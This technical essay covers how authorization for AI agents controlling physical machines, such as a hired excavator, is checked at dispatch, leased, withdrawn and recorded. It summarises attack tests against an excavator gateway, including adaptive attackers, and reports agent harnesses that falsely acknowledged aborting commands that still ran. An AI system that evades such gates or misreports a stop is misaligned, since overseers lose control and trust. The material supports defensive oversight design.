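The gateway may also get no answer, for example because the park's server is down. It should then keep the engine off, as it would after a no. The attendant may need only a phone call to resolve a missing answer, whereas after a no from the park, someone has to request a new permission. The gateway should therefore report which part failed and why, as Chepuri and Srivastava's gate does with its reason codes.

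### Five yeses that don't belong together

Suppose X-17 moves to the west side. The current mandate covers the trench there, Tuesday's site permission for the east side is still in force, and the machine and the ground are fine. If the scope check uses only the mandate, all five checks pass at the gateway even though the park operator never approved the trench.

Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and illustrates it with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. A careless check finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), and lets the change through. Both facts are true, but no live approval covers version 8.

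To prevent this, one complete justification has to pass every test. If J is a justification and Cᵢ(J) means that it passes test i, the careless check requires only

∀i ∃J: Cᵢ(J)

which allows a different justification for each test. The correct requirement is

∃J ∀i: Cᵢ(J)

For the drain repair, the site permission and the order to X-17 should both contain a hash of the trench's location and dimensions. The gateway can then reject Tuesday's permission because it belongs to a different trench.

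### Where the last check has to run

The gateway may be using an outdated copy of the plant's state. D'Agati and colleagues tested this on emulated and physical industrial cells by having an operator's pause arrive shortly after a command. When the check used a copy of the state, there was always an interval in which it could miss a pause. It missed pauses that arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state closed the interval, because the controller ran the check and the command in the same cycle.

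They compared two kinds of check inside the controller. An interlock checks the present state, such as whether the line is paused. A version-conditional command carries the version number of the state the decision was based on, and the controller executes it only if that number is still the same. The difference matters when someone makes a change and then undoes it. If the park operator suspends the permission at 07:50 because of a smell of gas and restores it at 07:58, the permission will be active at 08:00 and an interlock would let X-17 start. A version-conditional command would fail, and someone would have to look at the job again, as a good permit to work also requires after a suspension.

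Version numbers can cause needless stops if they cover too much. When one number covered the whole plant and unrelated data kept changing, every valid command failed in the worst case. In the drain repair, X-17 would stop if the manager corrected the invoice address. D'Agati and colleagues avoided this by giving version numbers only to the data that the command depended on. When those data changed continuously, as sensor readings do, tracking whether the condition was still true worked better, though the load on the system grew with the number of conditions.

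X-17 can control the position of its arm, but the letting company controls the mandate and the park operator controls the site permission. Santos-Grueiro suggests a reservation for such cases. The park's server would issue a single-use permission for this exact trench that expires after, say, two minutes, and X-17 would use it when it starts. If the park operator changed its mind after issuing the reservation, X-17 might still start, but only within those two minutes.

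### A lease for one movement

Heydari Shahna and colleagues built a gateway of this kind for a simulated 30-tonne excavator in October 2026. A trusted operator issues a mission contract that states where the excavator may dump soil, which skills it may use and within what limits. A language model proposes an action. Other software computes the exact motion of the swing, boom, arm and bucket, and checks that the machine can perform it. If every check passes, the gateway issues a lease, which permits the excavator to perform that motion once.

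The lease binds the following together with a keyed hash, so that nobody without the gateway's secret key can change any part:

- the proposed action and the exact motion
- the version of the mission contract, and the operator's grant
- the machine's measured position at approval, and how far its joints may drift before the start
- a one-time number, the identity of the request, the time of issue and the expiry time

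At dispatch, the moment when the gateway releases the motion to the machine, it goes through five steps:

1. Verify the lease's keyed hash and dates, and that nobody has used it.
2. Compare the hashes of the action, the motion, the position recorded at approval and the current mission contract with those in the lease.
3. Check again that the operator's grant is still valid and covers the action.
4. Measure the joints and check that they have not drifted too far.
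5. Mark the lease as used, open a record and release the motion.

The gateway locks the contract and the list of withdrawn grants during these steps, so a withdrawal comes either before the check, which then fails, or after dispatch.

Once the excavator starts moving, a supervisor program checks every 10 milliseconds whether the grant and the contract are unchanged and whether the joints are following the approved motion. If any check fails, the program closes the record and starts a controlled stop. The excavator needs a new lease to resume.

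For the drain repair, a lease issued on Wednesday morning would contain the hash of version 1 of the mandate. On Thursday, the lease would fail at the second step if version 2 had reached X-17's gateway.

### 552 attacks and 120 ordinary cases

Heydari Shahna and colleagues first tested their gateway and 13 alternatives at the level of commands, without moving soil. They used 23 kinds of attack and five kinds of legitimate request, with 24 variations of each.

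| What the gate checks | Unauthorized actions let through in 552 attack cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Only whether the motion is physically possible | 504 |
| Only the mission's limits | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the token at dispatch | 120 |
| Everything again at dispatch, with an exactly unchanged position | 0 |
| The complete method, with a tolerance for drift | 0 |

A gate could fail in at most 504 cases, because the other 48 tested different protections. The token-only gate's 120 failures are the clearest evidence for checking twice. This gate checked everything at approval, but at dispatch it checked only whether the token was authentic, unexpired and unused. It therefore missed permissions withdrawn in between, replaced contracts or targets, and changes in the machine's state.

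The complete method also admitted all 120 legitimate requests. The gate that required an exactly unchanged position rejected 24 of them because the tool had moved by 4 mm, well within the permitted 10 mm. In later tests with a loaded hydraulic excavator, the position had changed slightly in all 52 delayed starts, so the exact rule would have rejected every one. The complete method allowed each joint to drift by about 5.5° to 6.6°, depending on the motion.

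The researchers chose these attacks themselves, so a zero in the table does not mean the method is unbreakable. They also tried automated attackers that saw each decision and adjusted their next attempt. These attackers failed against the complete method in 5,120 attempts, but succeeded in every campaign against every gate except the two with zeros in the table.

### When the site closes under a full bucket

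In the next tests, the simulated excavator carried about 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes of soil, and the operator could close a site by withdrawing permission to dump there. When the site closed half a second after approval but before dispatch, the excavator still delivered the full load there if the gate didn't check for withdrawal. Under the complete method, it held the load until the site had reopened and the gateway had issued a new lease, then delivered it.

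A check at dispatch cannot help if the site closes later. The researchers therefore closed it at ten different times during the movement, in each of four digging conditions, and compared four responses:

| Response to the closure | Most soil on the closed site | Peak load on the swing drive | Swing back | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, because the gate checks only at dispatch | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
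| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% of its nominal limit | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop without curling the bucket back | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with the bucket curled back (the complete method) | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

The swing drive figures come from closures while the machine was turning. When closures came before dumping began, both freezing and the complete method kept all the soil off the site. The 0.33 m³ figure comes from closures during dumping and includes soil already in the air.

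Freezing spills less because the bucket's target stops at once. In a planned stop, the joints slow down along a smooth curve and continue to move a little, so the bucket can release more soil before it curls back. For each joint, the curve is a polynomial

u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵

Its six coefficients follow from six requirements: the position, speed and acceleration at the start have to match the current motion, and the joint has to end at a chosen position with no speed or acceleration. Without the correction for the bucket, a joint with position p, speed v and acceleration b ends at

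p + Tv/2 + T²b/12

after a stop of duration T. If the excavator is turning steadily at 0.3 radians per second and stops in two seconds, it turns another 0.3 radians, or about 17°. The program tries durations from half a second to eight seconds and takes the first that keeps the joints, cylinders and oil flow within their limits.

Freezing stops the target immediately, which is good for the bucket but hard on the swing drive, because several tonnes of steel and soil are still turning. The drive worked at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the excavator overshot and swung back by almost 25°. The planned stop was gentler but needed room, since the machine turned up to 33° further. Over that angle, a bucket 6 m from the centre of the machine travels about 3.5 m and could end at the wall of Building B.

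These results suggest freezing while the bucket empties and using the planned stop while the machine turns, but no tested configuration did both. If a person is in the way, the ordinary emergency stop has to take priority over both.

The study was done entirely in simulation and assumed a trustworthy operator, correct sensors and a correct clock. It also paused the simulated excavator while the software calculated the stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep turning during that time, by about 4° if it turned at 30° per second, and its bucket would keep emptying. A real machine with the same software may therefore spill more than the study reported.

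### Authority that lapses by itself

A permission can stop being justified even if nobody withdraws it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent evaluated in a calm market. If the market becomes turbulent, the evaluation no longer applies, even though the agent, its software and its written policy have not changed. Shajari's system then reduces what the agent may do, for instance by lowering its trading limit or requiring human approval. This is a form of continuous authorization, which means checking permission during an activity as well as before it. Shajari traces the idea to usage control, an older method of managing access.

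Each change in the agent's authority increases a counter, which Shajari calls an epoch. An order approved in epoch 41 may still be in a queue when the agent's limit falls and epoch 42 begins. The program at the end of the queue rejects the order because of its old epoch, and the agent has to apply again. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

For X-17, heavy rain on Thursday morning could have the same effect as a turbulent market. The park operator may have accepted a 5.2-tonne machine because an inspector found the ground firm on Tuesday. The inspection report is still genuine, but it describes the ground before the rain. The gateway could limit X-17 to the paved area until someone reinspects the ground, which is less disruptive than cancelling the job.

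A token may also remain valid after its task is complete, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. X-17's last grant runs until 14:00, but if the trench is finished at 11:00, the grant should end then, before anyone uses the excavator for another small job.

### HDP-P's four classes of action

Some actions deserve stricter checks because nobody can undo them. Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), the HDP draft for physical machines, divides actions into four classes:

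| Class | Meaning | Examples | What the machine needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding a position | An ordinary HDP token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Moving an object, opening a door | A valid token for physical actions, and a log entry |
| 2 | Irreversible under normal conditions | Cutting material, dispensing a fluid | The same, and the principal's confirmation |
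| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | A surgical incision | Explicit permission in the token, and confirmation from two people |

The software that plans the robot's work has to classify each action based on the robot's real surroundings, not a simulation. If nobody confirms a Class 2 or 3 action in time, the robot has to stop safely. The draft also requires checking whether authority has been withdrawn immediately before every such action.

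Digging the trench in clear ground is probably Class 1, since the contractor can refill it. Digging beside a gas pipe may be Class 3. The draft does not define how large an "action" is. A trench 6 m long, 1.2 m deep and 60 cm wide holds about 4.3 m³ of soil, or 29 loads of a 0.15 m³ bucket. If each load near a cable counts as a Class 2 action, the manager could receive dozens of requests and develop approval fatigue. The manager would be more likely to pay attention if asked for one confirmation per marked section of the trench.

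Each token also contains an identifier for one machine and a hash of its AI model. A token for X-17 should therefore fail on X-22, and on X-17 if someone has replaced the model. But Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo* lists only six checks, which cover the signature, two class limits, forbidden zones, force and speed. None compares the machine or its model with the token. The description of the company's software package, *HDP-P*, doesn't list such a comparison either. If the software makes only the listed checks, it would accept X-17's token on X-22.

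The definitions of the classes are not settled either. Helixar's *When AI Agents Control Physical Systems* (2026) describes Class 3 simply as physical actuation, so two people would have to confirm every movement of the arm. The draft itself leaves open whether a general standard or separate rules for each industry should define the classes.

A more serious conflict arose in October. HDP-P uses HDP tokens to decide whether a robot may act, but the latest version of the underlying protocol forbids any service from using a token to allow or refuse an action. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) defines a token as only a record for later examination. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had argued that running a second access-control system beside the existing one is a well-known hazard, because it gives attackers another target and its refusals can confuse the first system. Dalugoda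 wrote both specifications, so he may revise HDP-P to match. Until then, it seems safer to use another kind of grant for the gateway and keep HDP for the records.

There is little evidence of how well HDP-P works. In the abstract of his paper on the Zenodo research archive, Dalugoda reports that HDP-P blocked unauthorized Class 3 actions on a simulated robot arm in less than 100 milliseconds. A search found no independent tests.

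### A stale map in a warehouse

Both HDP-P and the excavator's gateway rely on the machine having accurate information about its location and surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of 11 research fields, finds that none provides a complete check between an AI model's proposal and a physical action. Some research examines whether an instruction is malicious, some whether a motion is possible, and some whether the sensors are reliable. The paper calls for a check that covers all of these, along with timing, site rules, a fallback and a record of the decision. Its author heads a company in this field, so he has an interest in finding such a gap, but the excavator study fits his description.

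His example is a warehouse robot with an old map. Someone tells it to drive to a pallet, and it plans a shortcut through an aisle that the map shows as clear. The instruction is harmless and the speed is acceptable, so neither a content filter nor a motor controller objects. The missing check is whether the robot has reliable evidence that the aisle really is clear. At speed v, with a reaction time τ, braking deceleration b and a safety margin d, the robot needs a stopping distance of

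vτ + v²/(2b) + d

A robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 s, a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m of free space to stop. If a pallet blocks its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 m, it should not go ahead at that speed, however high its planner's confidence.

A system can check an action against every state that the evidence allows, instead of only the most likely one. The drain mandate forbids using the excavator within 0.5 m of a marked cable. If X-17's measured position may be wrong by 0.3 m in any direction, the bucket has to stay at a measured distance of at least 0.8 m from the cable. With a more accurate receiver, the excavator could dig closer without breaking the rule.

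### After the stop

If X-17 loses its authority halfway through the job, there may be soil in its bucket and 3 m of open trench behind a building that people use. Stopping the engine prevents further digging, but somebody could still fall into the trench. Fencing or refilling the trench is also work on the park operator's land, so a strict gateway might block X-17 from doing it.

The parties should therefore agree on a fallback beforehand. The mandate and the site permission could allow X-17 to lower its bucket and move away from the edge after any withdrawal, and allow the attendant to fence and cover the trench. Refilling the trench should require a separate decision, because it could bury a damaged pipe. The emergency stop has to work without any of these permissions, and Helixar Labs requires the same of robots that use HDP-P.

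Before X-17 resumes, the gateway has to repeat the whole check, and someone should measure the trench. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* distinguishes an action that is allowed to go ahead from one that has happened, and warns that the outcome may be unknown after a timeout. If X-17 loses contact after its last movement, the plan may still show 3 m left to dig when only 2 m remain. Repeating that movement under a new lease would make the trench too long.

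### What the checks cost

The calculations take almost no time. The excavator's gateway needed a median of 0.5 milliseconds per case, and Santos-Grueiro's system added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds. D'Agati and colleagues' software checked about 150 commands per second on one core of a small embedded board. These figures exclude time spent waiting for a manager to respond.

Needless stops are more expensive. Let p be the probability that a check prevents an accident on a given job, H the cost of that accident, f the probability of a needless stop and c its cost. In purely financial terms, the check is worthwhile if

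pH > fc

Suppose a needless stop costs €300 and happens on one job in ten, an average of €30 per job. If a cut cable costs €30,000, the check pays for itself when it prevents one cut cable in 1,000 jobs. These figures are invented, and there are no measurements of p for hired excavators. The risk of injury is a reason to accept more needless stops than the formula suggests.

A system that stops too often can become less safe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many approval requests lead to broad "remember my approval" permissions. An attendant who has had to restart X-17 after five needless stops may look for a way to bypass the gateway. In the excavator study, none of the 112 supervised runs stopped needlessly, but the sensors were simulated, so the study didn't test whether mud on real sensors would cause such stops.

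One way to limit needless stops is to check each part only as often as it can change or do harm. For X-17, that could look like this:

| Part | When to check | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | At the start, then every minute | Finish the current bucket load, then wait |
| Site permission | At the start, then every minute | Finish the current bucket load, then wait |
| Machine and software | At the start and after any restart or update | Do not start |
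| Scope | Before each new movement | Refuse the movement |
| Physical state | Continuously | Stop at once |

Checking the mandate and the site permission every 10 milliseconds would be pointless if the gateway only reread its own copy. In the simulation, the gateway received notice of a closure immediately, while X-17 would have to query a server. If it sent one query a minute and each bucket load took 20 seconds, it could dig about three more loads after the manager had cancelled the work. Querying every ten seconds would reduce this to one load at most, but would also cause more stops on a site with a poor signal.

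## Changing or cancelling an order already passed on

An excavator that checks the letting company's server for the current mandate will receive Wednesday's change within about a minute of starting up. Most of the chain works from copies instead, which the manager's change at 17:00 doesn't update. The evidence on how to withdraw such copies comes from protocol specifications, small software tests and a mathematical model, so applying it to a building site is an extrapolation.

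### Where the east-side trench survives

By 17:05, the company's server and its agent have version 2 of the mandate, with the trench on the west side. Everyone else still has version 1:

| Copy | What it contains on Wednesday evening | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's job system | "Drain, Building B, east side, Thursday 08:00" | Someone opens the agent's e-mail and edits the job |
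| Excavator firm's schedule | X-17, booked for the east-side trench | A new order from the contractor |
| Mission file on X-17 | The rectangle on the east side, loaded at the depot at 16:00 | A new file, which needs a signal or a visit to the depot |
| Park's gate list | X-17 and its attendant, 07:45 to 16:15, for the east-side trench | The park operator changes the entry |
| Attendant's work sheet | East side, printed at 16:30 | A phone call and a pen |

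Correcting one copy of an order leaves the others unchanged. If the contractor edits its job system at 18:00, the excavator firm's schedule stays wrong until the contractor sends a new order. Software can also undo a correction. Someone at the excavator firm might hear of the change by phone and load the west-side rectangle onto X-17 at 19:00. If the firm's schedule still contains the old job and sends its jobs to the machines overnight, X-17 will have the east-side rectangle again by morning.

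The same thing happens in purely digital work. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan.

### Cancelling under MCP and A2A

The agent could try to cancel the order it placed on Monday. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) both have a standard message for this, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

The Model Context Protocol has separate rules for short requests and long tasks. Its *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July revision, covers short requests. The client cancels by sending a notice or closing the response stream, depending on the type of connection. The server should then stop and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel it. A client that receives no response therefore can't tell whether a booking was cancelled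 or completed. The specification also advises clients to ignore any response that arrives after they cancel. This is risky for a physical order, because the late response may confirm that the contractor has booked an excavator.

A drain repair fits better under the rules for long tasks. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes a draft extension in which the server gives the client a task number for checking progress or cancelling. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still appear as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, but the letting company's agent should keep them and continue checking the task's status.

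The agent should also keep a list of its task numbers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision removed MCP's method for listing tasks, so an agent that has lost a number can't use that method to find the order it needs to cancel.

A2A lets a client list the tasks it is allowed to see. When the client asks to cancel a task, the server tries to stop it and returns its updated state. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says success "is not guaranteed", for example because the task has finished or has reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. A2A also treats the other agent's internal plans and tools as private, so the letting company's agent may see its task with the contractor but not the contractor's booking with the excavator firm.

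Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the version frozen in March, explains that trying to cancel a finished task produces an error. This could easily happen in the drain repair. If the contractor's agent defines the task as "book an excavator for Thursday", the task is complete once the booking goes through. On Wednesday evening, a cancellation request would correctly return this error, although nobody has started to dig. The agent would need to open a new task to withdraw the booking.

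*Cancel task*, from the US defence company Anduril, documents a more informative reply in the company's interface for assigning tasks to machines. The system immediately cancels a task that it hasn't yet sent to the machine's agent. Once it has sent the task, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible and must either mark the task as ended or return an error with an explanation. If the agent refuses, the work continues, but the sender knows to follow up by phone.

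### A receipt, an ended process and a revoked token

Suppose the agent receives an acknowledgement, ends its own booking process and revokes the token it used to place the order. All three steps succeed, but none of them proves that X-17 will stay switched off:

| What the agent knows | What this proves | How X-17 can still dig on the east side |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's system acknowledged the cancellation | The system received the request | The excavator firm already has the booking |
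| The booking process ended | That program is no longer running | Its order is still in the contractor's job system |
| The authorization server revoked the token | The server will reject that token from now on | The contractor checked it on Monday and won't check again, or X-17 uses a different credential |

Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse these gaps for digital agents in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They argue that after a program ends, the authority it received can persist in many forms, including queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations with another company. Revoking one token ends only one of these forms of authority.

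A program can even send a false acknowledgement about its own actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tests an agent harness, the software that runs a language model and its tools. In one mode, a user interrupted a 30-second command, and the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion". In all three attempts, the command still ran to the end and had its full effect. Three attempts are too few to show how often such errors occur across different products.

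*Stop Means Stop* (2026) measures similar failures in several agent frameworks. It uses the term "cancellation orphan" for work that continues after its caller has cancelled it, and notes that programmers have known about the problem for forty years. The paper distinguishes this problem from the AI safety question of whether an agent has an incentive to avoid interruption. A framework can leave a tool running even when the agent is willing to stop.

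The proposed remedy is a gate outside the framework, at the point where tools take effect. After a stop, the gate can reject an action even if the framework hasn't ended the process that issued it. The gateway on X-17 could also reject hydraulic commands this way if it has been notified of the stop.

### How the news reaches the machine

Authority that expires needs no cancellation message. If X-17's credential ends at 09:00, the excavator has to stop then, even if nobody can reach it. But the expiry must apply to the authority to dig, not just to a record of the task. MCP tasks can have a time limit after which the server may mark them as failed and delete them, but this doesn't ensure that a contractor outside the server has stopped.

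In comparing ways to follow an A2A task, Ghumare notes that a machine can send a status query even from behind a firewall that blocks incoming messages. A pushed notice is faster because the sender doesn't wait for a query, but it can fail to arrive. Ghumare says senders should retry and receivers should be prepared for duplicates.

In both protocols, the provider normally pushes notices of its progress to the customer. Notice of withdrawn authority has to go from the customer to the provider. The letting company could let the contractor, the excavator firm and X-17 subscribe to the status of the drain mandate. A notice would then reach them quickly when they were online. If the notice was lost, a regular status query would reveal the withdrawal, and if both failed, the mandate's expiry would limit the damage.

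Version numbers don't make any of this faster, but they keep late messages from overriding newer ones. Suppose the manager moves the trench to the west side in version 2 and back to the east side in version 3. If the notice about version 2 arrives last, X-17 can ignore it because version 3 is newer. The same rule would have protected X-17 from the excavator firm's overnight update, which contained version 1.

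### How long an old order can stay live

Suppose the manager withdraws an order just after X-17 has received a credential for it. If X-17 stops whenever it can't renew its credential, the longest time for which it can still follow the old order is

L = c + p + d + s

Here c is the cache lifetime, meaning how long X-17 may rely on the credential or status it has already stored. The polling interval p is the time between checks, d is the longest delivery delay for an answer, and s is the time X-17 needs to stop. The table uses invented values, including 20 seconds to finish the current bucket load:

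| | 24-hour credential | 15-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| Cache lifetime, c | 24 h | 15 min |
| Polling interval, p | 1 min | 1 min |
| Delivery delay, d | 30 s | 30 s |
| Stopping time, s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Longest time the old order stays live, L | 24 h 1 min 50 s | 16 min 50 s |

If the excavator firm issued the 24-hour credential at 16:59 on Wednesday, it would remain valid until 16:59 on Thursday, which covers the whole job. The 15-minute credential would expire at 17:14 on Wednesday, so X-17 would need a new one before digging on Thursday.

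Losing the signal doesn't change these maximums if X-17 waits 30 seconds for an answer and treats silence as a refusal, but it does make the shorter credential less useful. If X-17 collects its credential at the depot at 07:00 and then has no signal, a 24-hour credential lets it work all day, while a 15-minute one expires before it starts. If X-17 instead treats silence as permission to continue, the formula gives no limit, because nobody knows when the signal will return.

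Expiry also depends on the clock. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the time source is authenticated and the clock's error has a known limit. If X-17's clock can be ten minutes slow, a 15-minute credential can last 25 minutes.

A longer-lasting credential is safer when combined with the status queries already recommended for the mandate. If X-17 has a signal and the server always answers from the current record, c is zero for the status, so X-17 would stop within 1 minute 50 seconds. Without a signal, it could continue until the credential expired. For the drain, the attendant could phone the letting company at 07:50 and then release a four-hour credential. This would be long enough for the trench, and an old order could remain in effect for only about four hours instead of a day.

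The credential's issuer must have current information too. If the excavator firm issues a new credential every 15 minutes from a schedule that still contains version 1, X-17 always has a fresh credential for the wrong trench. When news passes through n parties before reaching the machine, their delays add up:

L = (c₁ + p₁ + d₁) + … + (cₙ + pₙ + dₙ) + s

A contractor who checks e-mail once a day may not see a change or cancellation for up to 24 hours, and shortening the life of X-17's credential can't make up for that delay. Allowing X-17 or its attendant to check the letting company's server directly would avoid the delays in the contractor's and excavator firm's offices.

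### One excavator, two principals

If the letting company cancels everything that descends from its order, it could also cancel work that someone else still wants. Suppose the park operator has also hired X-17 for Thursday, to clear a ditch near the entrance after the drain repair. If the excavator firm put both jobs into one booking, cancelling that booking would leave the ditch blocked.

Zhu and Wang describe a digital version of this problem. A remote worker acts under authority from two sources, A and B. A task for A has queued a message and made a reservation with another company. The controller then receives a cancellation receipt, revokes the original token and sees its own process end, but the worker can still read the queued message and use the reservation. If the worker is left running, it could finish A's task using the permission it still has from B. Deleting it would prevent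 this, but would also end its legitimate work for B.

To separate the two, Zhu and Wang record which combinations of authority are enough for each activity. Let A be the letting company's authority and B the park operator's. Either customer's order is a sufficient reason to drive X-17 to the park, so the sufficient sets are

{A} or {B}

The trench needs both the letting company's order and the park operator's consent, so there is only one set:

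{A, B}

If A withdraws, the trip can continue under B's authority, but the trench can't be dug. The switch to B must be explicit: the system has to confirm that B's authority is current, approve the same activity with nothing added, and issue a single-use receipt. Crossing out the letting company's name on the booking would not be enough. The excavator firm would also have to remove the drain mission from X-17, or the machine might still dig the trench when it arrives to work on the ditch.

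VERA, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, also preserves access to a shared agent as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. Zhu and Wang additionally account for messages and reservations sent under the old authority before anyone withdrew it.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang's method, published in September 2026, aims for what they call "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original source of authority, and quiescence means that nobody can start another protected action under the authority it has withdrawn. The method works as follows:

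1. The root's ledger makes a cut. It permanently ends the current authorization period, or epoch, and begins the next. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or widen a grant under the old epoch. The ledger also fixes the list of providers and of messages in transit.
2. Each provider installs a fence, a rule at the point where it accepts an action for execution. The fence rejects every later action that relies on the old epoch.
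3. Each provider accounts for its remaining tasks, credentials, timers and reservations. It must show that each one has ended, can no longer have an effect, went through before the fence, or continues under another authority.
4. A program matches the messages between providers. For each message sent, there must be a record that the recipient accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired.
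5. An independent verifier checks the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The cut only stops new grants, so an order authorised earlier can still get through until the provider's fence is in place. If one does, the provider must issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the order before the fence. It determines this from the sequence of entries in its own log, so providers don't need perfectly synchronised clocks.

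Matching messages is necessary because every provider can report an empty list while an order is still in transit. The contractor could check its outgoing orders just before sending one, and the excavator firm could check its incoming orders just before receiving it. Both would correctly report no orders, but the order for X-17 to dig a trench would still go through.

The verifier can reach one of three conclusions:

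| Result | Meaning | In the drain repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete and the old authority can start nothing new | Every provider has blocked version 1 and accounted for earlier orders |
| Not quiescent | The verifier knows of work that is still live | The excavator firm reports an open booking for the east side |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory | The contractor hasn't replied |

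If the verifier finds live work, the result is "not quiescent" even when other evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a quiescent one. Zhu and Wang show that an outside observer can't do better than an indeterminate result when a provider offers no reliable status query, fence, expiry or receipt. For example, a contractor who has cancelled a job can look the same as one who has forgotten to cancel it until the work is due to start.

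### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang tested their software in 17 cases. The most useful comparison involved a worker that had already scheduled an action. It acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

| Protection besides the cancellation | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
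| Cut and fence, with a restart or a process that had opened the old record | 2 | Rejected in both |

The other cases included missing evidence, unfinished messages and a task that continued under a second source of authority. All 17 cases produced the expected result. Of the 11 that tested the three possible conclusions, six were quiescent, three were not quiescent and two were indeterminate. A separate checking program produced the same results for all 17 and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered.

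These tests are small, and Zhu and Wang designed both the software and the cases. The actions were harmless data records on a local system, with no outside providers. The tests support the claim that the software follows its rules and illustrate why a cut needs a fence, but they don't measure how well the method would work between real companies.

A separate mathematical proof covers networks of providers, but only if the list of providers is complete, every route to an action passes a fence, and the providers report honestly. If the excavator firm hires another operator who isn't added to the list, the certificate doesn't cover that operator.

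Zhu and Wang also do not claim that physical work has stopped. Their definition allows an action to continue if a provider accepted it before its fence, so what may continue depends on what counts as one action. If the excavator firm treats its acceptance of the booking as the last authorization decision, the whole trench counts as one action accepted before the fence. The verifier could then correctly certify quiescence while X-17 could still dig on the east side on Thursday.

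The firm should therefore put the fence immediately before each movement, as the gateway that issues leases to the simulated excavator does. At most one movement would then be past the fence, and the machine's own controls would have to stop it safely.

### Replacing version 1 with version 2

If the agent issued version 2 on Wednesday without first withdrawing version 1, both could be in effect overnight. The contractor might treat the west-side trench as a second job, or combine parts of both orders. The following procedure applies the ideas above to the drain repair and is meant to prevent this, but nobody has tested it on a building site.

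1. **Suspend version 1.** The manager marks it as suspended on the company's server, and the agent stops passing it on. The agent phones the attendant first, because the attendant can keep the engine off even if every computer still has the old order. It then notifies the excavator firm, the contractor and the park operator.
2. **Collect acknowledgements.** Each party should state which version it has blocked, where it has removed the old order, and to whom it had passed it on. The excavator firm might reply, "Version 1 removed from the schedule and from X-17 at 18:20. Printed sheet with the attendant." The attendant should write "suspended" on the sheet, or destroy it.
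3. **Issue version 2, but don't activate it yet.** The manager signs the new mandate, and the parties create new grants that refer to its hash. The excavator firm loads the new mission file onto X-17, whose gateway keeps it locked.
4. **Obtain new site permission.** The park operator has to approve the exact trench in version 2, and anyone who has to reissue a digging permit does so now.
5. **Release version 2.** The manager permanently withdraws version 1 and activates version 2. X-17 may start only after its usual checks at the site.

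The contractor's office may be closed, so its acknowledgement might not arrive before Thursday. If it doesn't, the agent won't know whether the contractor has dropped version 1 and should assume that it hasn't. The repair can still go ahead if the contractor cannot dig without going through someone who has blocked version 1. The attendant controls excavator X-17, but the contractor might send a different one, so the park operator should also withdraw its permission for the east-side trench. If the park cannot enforce this, the agent should delay the repair until it reaches the contractor.

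If the park operator refuses the west-side trench and the manager decides to return to the east side, the manager should issue version 3 with the original location instead of reactivating version 1. Some parties will already have blocked version 1, and others may have missed the whole exchange. A new number lets the attendant distinguish the reconfirmed order from Monday's, even though both describe the same trench.

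If the new permission hasn't arrived by 08:00 on Thursday, version 2 stays locked and nobody digs behind Building B. X-17 can still clear the ditch near the entrance, because the park operator's order for that work doesn't depend on the drain repair.

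## Keeping records and deciding who is answerable

Suppose nobody follows that procedure, and on Thursday X-17 digs on the east side, as Monday's order required. The letting company refuses to pay for a trench it no longer wanted. The contractor demands its €3,600, because its office opened the e-mail about the change only on Thursday afternoon. To settle this, someone has to establish what each party had allowed and what it knew at 08:00, and apply the law to those facts. According to a panel that Biometric Update covered, the law of delegation developed around estate agents and other human representatives, so applying it to an AI agent's order is an extrapolation.

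### What to write down

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Every version, with its signature and the times at which it took effect and ended | What the letting company wanted at 08:00 |
| Grants | Each grant, with the hash of the one before it | Who could order what from whom |
| Site permission | Area, hours and machine, and any suspension or withdrawal | Whether the park operator had agreed to this trench |
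| Machine evidence | X-17's signed answer, its software version and its operator's name | Which machine dug, and who controlled it |
| Checks at dispatch | Each question, with the answer, its source and the time | What people knew when the engine started |
| Changes and acknowledgements | When each notice left, arrived and got a reply | When the contractor could have known about the west side |
| Result | Measurements, photographs, an inspection and tests | What X-17 dug, and whether the drain works |

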